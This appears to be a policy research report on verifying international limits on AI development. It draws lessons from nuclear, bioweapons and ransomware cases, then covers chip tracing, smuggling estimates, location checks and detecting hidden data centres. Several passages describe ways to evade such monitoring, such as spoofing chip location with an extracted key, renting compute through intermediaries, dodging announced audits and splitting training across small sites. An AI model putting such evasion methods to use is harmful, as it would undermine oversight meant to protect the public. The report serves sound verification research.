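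The CIA infiltrated a Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts for A.Q. Khan's network. Spy satellites followed a shipment to Dubai, where somebody relabelled it "used machinery" and loaded it onto the German-owned ship BBC China, according to PBS Frontline World. American and British officials told the German government, which contacted the shipping company. The ship made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in Italy on 4 October 2003, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux*. Investigators found several thousand centrifuge components on board.

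Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. The seizure also led to a raid near Johannesburg, where investigators found a system built to run 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. Once assembled in Libya, the system could have produced enough uranium for several bombs a year.

The US government presented the seizure as proof of the value of its Proliferation Security Initiative, which then had 16 participating countries (DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*). Participants use their own laws and ports to stop suspicious cargo, with no treaty or inspectorate. The initiative was only a few months old, and it is hard to say how much it added. The operation needed American and British intelligence, German influence over the shipowner and an Italian port, but these four governments were allies and could have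 cooperated without the initiative. The case is therefore good evidence for coordination, but weaker evidence for the initiative itself.

The United States also waited a long time to act. Robert Einhorn, a senior State Department official until August 2001, told the Los Angeles Times in *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* that the country could have stopped the network as it then knew it "at any time". Officials kept watching so that they could later eliminate the whole network, and intelligence agencies worried about exposing their sources. Bush administration officials thought that waiting had worked.

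But waiting let the network ship processed uranium to Libya before the seizure. According to Kelley, Western agencies knew a lot about Libya's dealings with Khan, but all were surprised to learn that Libya had also received drawings and instructions for a nuclear bomb. Even Pakistan's government may have been uninformed. President Pervez Musharraf said Washington gave him no evidence until October 2003, while the State Department said it had passed on information for years (Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*). Prosecutors later had trouble pursuing the network's members, and American RadioWorks reports that the Swiss authorities dropped part of their case against the family accused of organising the Malaysian shipment.

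### Soviet biological weapons under a treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Britain's draft also included a ban on research and on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions. A few months before the signing, Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme. It grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. Reserve factories could have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

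The Biological Weapons Convention gave outsiders no right to visit the Soviet programme's facilities. The West learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect.

The programme continued after the American and British governments learned of it. Their leaders and officials raised it with Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, though Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992 and promised to shut it down, but left the same military officials in charge. Russia agreed that September to open its military laboratories, then dragged out the talks until they collapsed in 1996.

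Funding worked better than diplomacy. American and European programmes paid to convert Biopreparat and agricultural sites to civilian work, which gave Western officials access to them. But in 2014 Leitenberg reported that the three main military laboratories were still closed, so outsiders could not tell whether the programme had ended. The convention still has no formal verification system. According to the Wikipedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, only Russia has used the convention's complaint procedure, which it did in 2022 to pursue a debunked claim about Ukraine.

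The lack of inspections also hurt the side that complied. For about a year and a half after President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, an unsupervised American deception effort used a double agent to tell Moscow that the programme was secretly continuing. After interviewing Soviet officials, Leitenberg concluded that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to cheat. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the book he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas, says it may have reinforced an existing Soviet suspicion. Soviet intelligence never found the imaginary programme, but without inspections Moscow had no good way to confirm that it did not exist.

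### LockBit

LockBit was well known in cybersecurity, but it was an unattributed actor, meaning that people did not know who ran it. The group wrote ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and leased it to criminals called affiliates. An affiliate broke into a company, negotiated the ransom and passed 20% to LockBit's administrator, the only person who could supply the tool to unlock the files. According to the National Crime Agency's *Operation Cronos*, LockBit was responsible for a quarter of ransomware attacks in the year before the police acted.

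In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI, Europol and ten other partners infiltrated and took over the systems of the ransomware group LockBit. They obtained its source code, details of 194 affiliates and 1,000 keys for unlocking victims' files. They also used LockBit's website to expose affiliates and show that the group had broken its promises to keep them anonymous and delete stolen data. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) explains that this was meant to destroy trust within the business. In May the authorities named the administrator as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, imposed sanctions and offered a $10 million reward for his capture.

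LockBit's revenue fell by almost 80%, according to figures from the blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis cited in *Inside LockBit* (2025). Better evidence comes from a database that an unknown hacker leaked after breaking into LockBit's new system. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, checked the leak against Bitcoin transactions and police disclosures. Over 132 days from December 2024, 18 of 156 successful attacks (11.5%) ended in payment, compared with 54% for the earlier version of LockBit. A single ransom of about $2.1 million made up 86% of the new system's revenue, and most affiliates earned nothing.

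The police operation cannot explain all of that fall, because the share of all ransomware victims who paid also dropped, from 72.2% in 2023 to 28.8% in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures reported in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. That is a 2.5-fold fall, compared with 4.7-fold for LockBit. The two rates may not be strictly comparable, and the operation against LockBit may have encouraged other victims to refuse. The 54% is also uncertain because it comes from 80 payments in 148 attacks. LockBit's site named 1,876 victims in the same period, so the 148 were a small and possibly unusual sample. The operation did damage LockBit, but the 4.7-fold figure is only a rough measure of how much.

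The wider effect is even harder to see. Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* found that LockBit's affiliates moved to rival groups. The number of ransomware victims rose by 50% in 2025, although total payments fell by 8%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. More than one new group has appeared every week in 2026, according to Palmer's *A New Ransomware Threat Actor Emerges Every Week, Warns Report* (2026). LockBit itself is still active. It claimed 26 and 33 victims in consecutive weeks in June 2026 and has since claimed between four and ten a week, according to IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026). Criminals write these lists and may exaggerate, but LockBit is still posting them, so SC Media's description of it in July as "dismantled" is inaccurate.

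### What the successes had in common

| Case | What was secret | What outsiders could check beforehand | What exposed it | Time before exposure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Uranium enrichment and weapons research | Declared parts of one research centre | Post-war inspections guided by national intelligence | Years, then under eight weeks of inspections | Programme dismantled; Additional Protocol |
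| Fordow | A second Iranian enrichment plant | Declared nuclear sites | Intelligence from several states; Iran's letter came just before publicity | Two to three years of construction | Inspections; wider access that ended in 2021 |
| Khan network | Sales of centrifuges and bomb designs | Exports, under each country's own laws | CIA infiltration of a factory | Years, some of them under American watch | Cargo seized; Libya disarmed; trouble in court |
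| Soviet biological weapons | 40–50 facilities | Nothing | A defector | Over 14 years after the treaty took effect | Civilian sites opened; military laboratories stayed closed |
| LockBit | Who ran the group and worked with it | Nothing by right | Police infiltration | About four years | Weaker group; more attacks overall |

Intelligence or an insider was decisive in every case. The right to visit undeclared sites became useful once someone knew where to look. In Iraq and at Fordow, inspectors turned a suspicion into proof that other governments could accept. Western leaders had no such right in the Soviet case, so Gorbachev could simply deny their accusations. An AI agreement would need both intelligence and inspection rights, because inspectors without tips see only what the host chooses to show them. However, governments often withhold such tips from international bodies.

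Inspections also depend on strong outside pressure. Iraq admitted inspectors because it had lost a war and faced sanctions, and it still hid equipment and blocked their entry to sites. No government is likely to have that much leverage over a major AI power.

Controlling a scarce input did less to stop hidden nuclear programmes than one might expect. Iraq built a successful secret procurement network, and Khan evaded the export rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main group of nuclear exporters. But Khan's customers still needed precision parts, which allowed the CIA to infiltrate a factory and Italian authorities to seize a cargo. The controls created opportunities for detection, but using them still required active monitoring.

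All these conclusions rest on programmes that eventually became known. According to Kelley, South Africa built seven nuclear devices, secretly dismantled them by 1991 and disclosed this itself in 1993. If it had kept quiet, the full story might never have become known. The times in the table are probably too short, because a programme that is still secret has no end date to record. The record also leaves out governments that never cheated because they feared getting caught, which biases it in the other direction. With both groups missing, it can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

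### Uranium and chips

Enriched uranium and AI chips are both physical, expensive and hard to make. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, favours controls on chips because these traits make hardware easier to control than data or algorithms. Chips are easier to control than uranium at the point of production, because TSMC makes almost all the leading AI chips, whereas Iraq got uranium from three continents and its own fertiliser industry.

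Uranium is easier to account for than AI chips because the IAEA can measure it by weight. Iran estimated that it had fed 10,395 kilograms of uranium gas into the centrifuges at Natanz over about a year, and the agency's check gave 10,412, a difference of less than 0.2%. By contrast, researchers do not expect to be able to trace about a million AI chips from public records, which is enough to fill fifty secret sites of 20,000 chips each.

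Inspectors can also check past uranium enrichment more easily than past computing. Swabs at Natanz picked up particles enriched to as much as 4.4%, which was consistent with Iran's declared limit of 5%. A chip that has trained a dangerous model looks the same as one that has answered customer-service questions, and foreign governments cannot reliably see what a country's chips are computing. Harack and colleagues think rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today, but that about five years of serious work on special hardware could change that. Such hardware would help only at data centres that inspectors already knew about. Anyone hiding a programme can also rent chips in another country, which nobody can do with centrifuges.

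Electricity use, the clue at Tarmiya, could also help reveal a big data centre, which, like a calutron plant, needs far more power than most cover stories can explain. Detecting Fordow took two or three years, which was soon enough to catch it before it opened, but a secret AI project could finish its work in that time. Epoch AI's figures imply that the largest AI site grew about fourteenfold between 2024 and 2026.

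The biggest difference between AI models and weapons equipment is that models are easy to copy. Iraq needed nearly a hundred vehicles to move its magnets, whereas a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Khan's business dealt in both equipment and designs. Investigators could seize the centrifuges at Taranto, but they could never be sure how many copies of the bomb drawings existed. LockBit also lost control of copies of its own product. Somebody leaked the program that builds its ransomware in 2022, and people outside the group began to use it. Seizing LockBit's servers two years later could not remove those copies from circulation.

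The police could still attack LockBit's service, because affiliates depended on the administrator to unlock files. The company behind a closed AI model has similar control, but no one has that control over an open-weight model. Copying can also help defenders, since the police could offer LockBit's 1,000 keys to victims anywhere at almost no cost.

The most useful lesson from earlier regimes may be that insiders can expose hidden programmes. The secret Soviet programme needed staff at dozens of sites, and one of them eventually defected. A large AI project also needs builders, suppliers and engineers who might talk, although AI agents can now do some of the work and cannot defect as a person could. Governments in a coordinated programme could jointly promise protection and money to anyone who reports a secret project. Governments have already offered a $10 million reward for LockBit's administrator,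 and a similar reward for insiders would cost little unless someone came forward.

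## Can AI chips and rented computing be traced to their users?

In principle, governments could trace almost every new AI chip to its first buyer, because so few companies make them. Tracing gets harder with each resale, and the name of a chip's owner often doesn't reveal who is using it. An undisclosed actor that needs a lot of compute can therefore buy smuggled chips or rent legal ones through somebody else.

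### From the factory to the data centre

Only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the circuits of leading AI chips. TSMC relies on these machines in its chip factories and also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Three companies make that memory. Koopmanschap and Barten argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that this concentration would let governments count chips as they leave the factory and, in the worst case, stop production.

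After packaging, AI chips can take many routes to their users. American companies such as Nvidia design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but the chips may never enter the United States. For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, who said that a chip might pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that smugglers can step in at each sale.

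| Step | Who does it | What record exists | Who can demand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Machine sales and servicing | The Netherlands; the US has leverage through American parts |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Deliveries to packaging plants | South Korea and the US |
| Fabrication and packaging | Mostly TSMC | Chips made for each designer | Taiwan; the US through its export rules |
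| Server assembly | Supermicro, Dell and others | Orders, serial numbers, shipments | The US and the country with the factory |
| Resale | Distributors and resellers | Invoices and customs declarations | Each country, for trade on its own soil |
| Installation | Cloud companies and other owners | Inventories and electricity bills | The host country |
| Rental | Cloud companies | Customer accounts and payments | The host country and the provider's home country |

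The United States can regulate parts of this chain that lie outside its borders. Its rules presume that an advanced chip falls under export controls unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. In November 2026 the Commerce Department narrowed the ways factories and packaging companies can rebut this presumption for designers it has not approved, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That makes it harder for a front company to order its own chips from TSMC.

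American officials see much less after the first sale. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had no reliable way to know where chips end up after export. He also cited a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate on 3 December that smugglers were getting Nvidia chips into China. He said the problem lay "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

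### How many chips could somebody hide?

Production figures put a rough limit on how many AI chips could be held in secret. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million chips, of which 15.7 million have a named owner. It attributes about 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown. A secret cluster therefore couldn't exceed 4.5 million chips without a named owner's help. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace much of the remainder, which would lower the limit to around a million.

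How much compute a million chips provide depends on the type of chip. By Epoch AI's conversion rates, a million A100s, which are older Nvidia chips, would equal about 300,000 H100s, while a million of the newer GB200s would equal about 2.5 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. The million-chip limit therefore rules out a secret project far larger than the largest companies, but not one that matches them. In practice, a secret project would fall far short of the limit, since its owner would have to collect nearly every untraced chip in the world to reach it.

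A chip is "untraced" here if researchers using public information cannot name its owner. Most untraced chips are probably not hidden. A university with 200 chips may never appear in an analyst's report, but its supplier, tax office and electricity company all know about it. Other untraced chips are in warehouses or have broken down.

A chip counted as traced can still be missing, because Epoch AI does not follow serial numbers. It estimates total sales from company accounts, analysts and press reports, then uses similar evidence to divide the chips among owners. A 5% error in the total would be a million chips, as many as Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced.

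Owners can also lose or conceal chips they bought openly. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch cites. When Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites, it could account for about 86,000 of them but not the other 50,000, even though Megaspeed was their recorded owner.

Huang told the Senate that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections. He said that Nvidia came to suspect Megaspeed was keeping some of its boxes from the inspectors, and then stopped selling to it. The Korea Times reports that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, and that the Justice Department is investigating.

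### How Epoch estimated the smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives the best public estimate of the illegal trade. Its 90% interval for the compute that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025 runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. The researchers combined an estimate based on chips leaving the legal supply chain with one based on chips on sale in China.

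The first estimate sums the allegations in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, involving Megaspeed and the American server maker Supermicro, made up about nine-tenths of that total. Prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company, though they explicitly allege in the indictment only that servers worth $510 million reached China.

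Epoch AI then lowered the figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that a quarter of the trade is detected. This gave a median estimate of 530,000.

For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each might sell. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops. Epoch assumed there were between 38 and 150 vendors that year, each normally selling about 200 to 12,000 chips annually. After Epoch made an allowance for buyers who used no middleman, the median estimate was 700,000.

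The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. If investigators find 10% of the trade, they miss nine times as much as they find, but if they find 80%, they miss only a quarter as much. Epoch uses this range in its main text but gives 10% to 60% in a footnote. An earlier estimate from the newsletter ChinaTalk, 452,000 H100-equivalents, is fairly close to Epoch's, but this is weak confirmation because both build on the same study by the Center for a New American Security. It is still hard to argue that the trade is small, because the alleged cases alone would equal about a quarter of the compute that China acquired legally or made itself.

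The estimate also does not show who is using the chips. Selling them is legal inside China, and vendors look for customers fairly openly. The Chinese government could probably identify many of the buyers, so the chips are hidden mainly from the US government.

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry is a database of serial numbers, owners and locations, which sellers update each time a chip changes hands. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for AI agreements, seven of which include a registry. Taiwan and the United States could create most of the first entries, since Taiwan makes the chips and American companies design them. Keeping the entries accurate would require many more countries to take part, because a reseller in a country outside the scheme would have no duty to report a sale. Chips sold before the registry began would be entered only if their owners declared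 them.

Somebody also has to check that the entries are true. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to send employees to watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. Such checks are expensive, and hard to do for millions of chips.

A cheaper method uses the speed of light to work out how far away a chip could be. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply comes back within a millisecond, the chip is no more than 100 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay the reply but not speed it up, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot pass for one in Singapore. IAPS's *Location Verification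 for AI Chips* found that companies could add such checks cheaply through software alone, and recommended combining them with a central registry.

CSET compared signal checks with GPS, inventory software, video inspections, mail-in inspections and in-person visits. It found that only signal checks and in-person visits were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. In simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, visits never caught more diverted chips per dollar than signal checks, Tavenner reports. But Feldgoise says signal checks have serious limitations and wants inspectors to follow up the leads they produce.

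CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, though perhaps not Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait. The check also works only if the chip is switched on and connected. Huang said that data centres often leave servers in their boxes for weeks or months, so a chip's failure to respond is weak evidence of theft.

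An owner with physical access might also extract the chip's secret key and leave it in a device at the approved address while using the chip elsewhere. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

The United States can require location checks on American chips as a condition of export, but it cannot require them on chips designed and made in China. It also needs other governments' consent to send officials into foreign data centres. Beijing dislikes location checks even on American chips. In the summer of 2025, it summoned Nvidia's representatives to discuss location tracking and other alleged security risks, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

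### Customs cooperation

Customs officers can catch a diversion while the chips are in transit. American investigators have secretly put tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). BIS also uses trade data, intelligence, industry tips and visits to foreign buyers, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained.

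A government can hide a tracker in a crate alone, but comparing customs records requires help from every country the goods pass through. For trade into China, that means Malaysia, Singapore and anywhere else servers change hands. China has no reason to help enforce American export controls, though it might share its import records under an agreement that limited AI development on both sides.

### Who is renting the chips?

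Renting chips doesn't move them, so neither a registry nor a location check would show anything wrong. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be running ordinary services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

Only the cloud companies have exact figures for rented compute, so outsiders struggle to measure it even when the customer is well known. Epoch had to estimate OpenAI's compute from the electricity use that OpenAI disclosed, and the 90% interval runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents.

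Governments could require cloud companies to run identity checks like those that banks run on new clients. The companies would ask who the customer is, who ultimately owns the business and where the money comes from, and compare the answers with sanctions lists. Only two of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include such checks, far fewer than include a registry.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) own about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, so American law could cover a large part of this market. But a customer trying to hide its activity would look for another provider, perhaps a neocloud, one of the smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Every country that hosts a sizeable neocloud would then need to enforce the checks.

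Until recently, Chinese companies could generally rent restricted American chips abroad without breaking any rule. Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes this compute. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required data centres to have a licence for advanced American chips if they use them to provide "significant" compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop customers from getting around the export controls by working remotely through third countries.

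The rule gives cloud companies a strong reason to find out who owns their customers, but it leaves gaps. A Chinese buyer could use a front company with a nominal owner in another country. The rule doesn't cover a criminal group in Europe, or anyone who rents too little compute to count as significant. Identity checks also fail when an attacker uses a real customer's stolen credentials, such as the access key taken from one of Anthropic's customers.

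### Will the supply chain stay narrow?

Feldgoise says the goal of chip controls is to find and break up the large smuggling rings and make the trade more expensive. Supporters do not expect the controls to stop all smuggling. That goal seems realistic against a hidden project that needs tens of thousands of new chips. It would have to buy from many small dealers or risk somebody noticing one big order. Koopmanschap and Barten think no secret factory could make leading AI chips today, and that this is likely to remain true for some years.

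They address only what is technically possible and leave out law, business and national sovereignty, where many of the objections lie. When smugglers move to new countries, controls have to cover those countries too. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes how American restrictions grew from covering China and a few other countries in 2022 to covering all but 18 countries in early 2025. It warns that such broad controls make American companies less competitive and could push buyers towards other suppliers.

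The Chinese company Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, at least by rated performance, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Foreign governments can demand few records of Huawei's chips, so Chinese compute becomes harder to trace from abroad as Huawei's chips replace Nvidia's. Selling China more American chips may not slow this shift, since Tang and Tran (2026) found in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that Washington's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 did not seem to have slowed China's effort to replace American technology.

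Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further and argues that people will get around any single point of control. That is probably right over a decade, and it is already right for anyone who can make do with older chips or a small model. But the claim is too pessimistic about large projects outside China over the next few years, because they still depend on TSMC and a handful of other suppliers. Inside China, counting chips will become less and less informative unless Beijing agrees to take part.

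### Enforcement in late 2026

The United States has tightened enforcement quickly, and mostly without partners. The November rule covers rentals and also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American-owned buyers. Singapore got no exemption, although the State Department lists it as a signatory of that month's San Francisco Declaration.

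On 30 November Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. The software uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. It covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*), about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch's count.

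Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Fleet Intelligence announcement makes Foster's account easier to believe.

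*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to them. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott cleared the way for party leaders to attach this bill and two others to the annual defence bill. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chip-making machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give partner governments 150 days to align their own controls. None of the three bills is law yet.

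The details of the Chip Security Act could weaken it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who admits to having no legal training, examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would let the Commerce Department choose "periodic" on-site audits over signal checks, and an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips first, as Iraq moved its magnets. It also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. If that deadline survives and the bill passes this month, exporters may not have to track any chips until December 2027.

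## Can a hidden data centre be found?

A data centre with a hundred thousand AI chips is hard to hide, but a search could easily miss one with a few dozen. For sizes in between, the chance of finding one depends on how many sites the owner needs and whether the host country helps with the search.

To enforce a limit on AI development, governments would have to show that they knew about every site large enough to matter, and that each known site did only what its owner had declared. The search for unknown sites relies on evidence such as heat, electricity use and leaks from staff. At declared sites, inspectors can install meters and look around.

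*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, explains why verification must both monitor declared facilities and find undeclared ones. A government that means to cheat will choose the route least likely to expose it, so a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part. Perfect monitoring of declared facilities would push cheats to move their work to undeclared ones.

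### Six layers and three problems

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do both tasks on its own. They consider only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

| Layer | At a declared facility | Against hidden sites | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their work for confidential checks | Chips stop working without approval | Existing chips may not be secure enough |
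| Network taps | Devices copy the data that passes between chips | Inspectors track chips, or seal servers that run only under agreed rules | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how hard the chips are working | As for network taps | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report false declarations | Staff report secret sites | Loyal or frightened staff stay silent |
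| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | The same | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepts and hacking | The same | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the technology for chips, taps and sensors. Even when it is ready, it will counter hidden sites mainly by controlling chips before they disappear. For the million or so chips that researchers do not expect to trace, governments would depend on informants, interviewers and spies.

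Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into three problems: stopping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, stopping new chips from leaving the monitored system, and detecting capacity that is already hidden. They conclude that detection fails first as the size of a dangerous site shrinks. Inspectors who lose confidence in a monitored site can cut its power, and governments that lose track of new chips can halt production as a last resort. But nobody can switch off a site they have not found, and smaller sites are harder to find because they leave fewer traces and resemble more of the buildings around them.

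Two of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include no method of finding hidden sites. The omission would matter less if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, because they would then need to search only once, when the agreement began. Without such tracking, they would have to keep searching, and the search would get harder as better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute.

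### Satellites

The clearest sign of a large data centre from above is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws roughly 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat, which operators usually remove with rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The facility itself may occupy only about 2,000 square metres, and this much cooling is unusual for a building that small. About 43% of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 needs only ordinary air conditioning.

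Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellites as a reliable way to find data centres above about 10 megawatts. Their evidence is a single open-source project by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres. It recognised every one above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit may be lower than 10. Intelligence agencies may also do better than a public project. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, by Dan Parshall of the Canary Institute, repeats the 10-megawatt figure but cites Koopmanschap and Barten for it, so it is not independent support.

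The figure is also for a site that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest would probably be difficult to conceal. Because sites can be hidden, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers. They add that a government trying to avoid satellite detection would probably need more contractors and staff, any of whom might reveal the site.

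A satellite image also does not show what the computers inside a building are doing. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and most of them are presumably legitimate. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts. Analysts who spot a suspicious building still need other evidence that it holds AI chips.

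When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had used satellite images, permits and company documents to locate sites holding about 3 million AI chips, or 15% of the chips it had counted. It could name the owners of about five times as many. Its researchers looked only for large facilities that they could confirm from public sources, so a fuller search would find more. Still, the gap suggests that it is much easier to learn who owns chips than where they are.

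### Suppliers, staff and spies

To find smaller or better-disguised sites, investigators need evidence from documents and people. They can use building permits as well as suppliers' records, and auditors can check whether a company's payments match the facilities it has declared. A company can have the paperwork forged, but this adds another person who knows about the hidden site.

AI projects have usually involved hundreds of such people. According to Baker and colleagues, the published credits list 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of those who built and maintained the data centres.

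An employee at a secret site may not realise it is secret. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, so they can spot false claims. Inspectors would regularly meet staff in person, which would make it harder for an employer or government to silence employees. Staff could also report anonymously. Governments could set up such a programme much sooner than they could redesign chips.

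A state could still use a small, carefully vetted team and keep it under surveillance. As AI agents replace some of the engineers, Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could train the agents to report violations. A cheating developer could remove that training, but the people who removed it would also become potential informants.

Small sites need few staff even without AI agents. Parshall estimates that a site with 16 chips needs about one hands-on repair a year, so one or two technicians could look after 130 such sites. Electricians, internet providers and workers in the same building might also notice something unusual, but they would have to recognise its importance.

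Experience with electricity theft suggests how useful informants might be. In 2013, tip-offs, the police and other outside sources supplied 24% of the theft leads at five British energy companies, while data analysis supplied 8%. These shares may have changed as meters have improved.

### What electricity records reveal

Parshall studied whether American grid data could reveal a site with 16 H100 chips. That is the largest cluster that could go unregistered under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. One such site is far too small to train a frontier model. But a group of small sites can do the work of a large one through distributed training, in which each site trains a copy of the same model and the sites periodically combine their changes to its weights.

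Servers with sixteen chips draw about 16 kilowatts, and cooling raises the total to about 26. An average American household uses 1.2 kilowatts, so the site needs as much electricity as about 20 households, day and night. Parshall concludes that such a load would stand out on a household meter, which leaves commercial and industrial customers to check.

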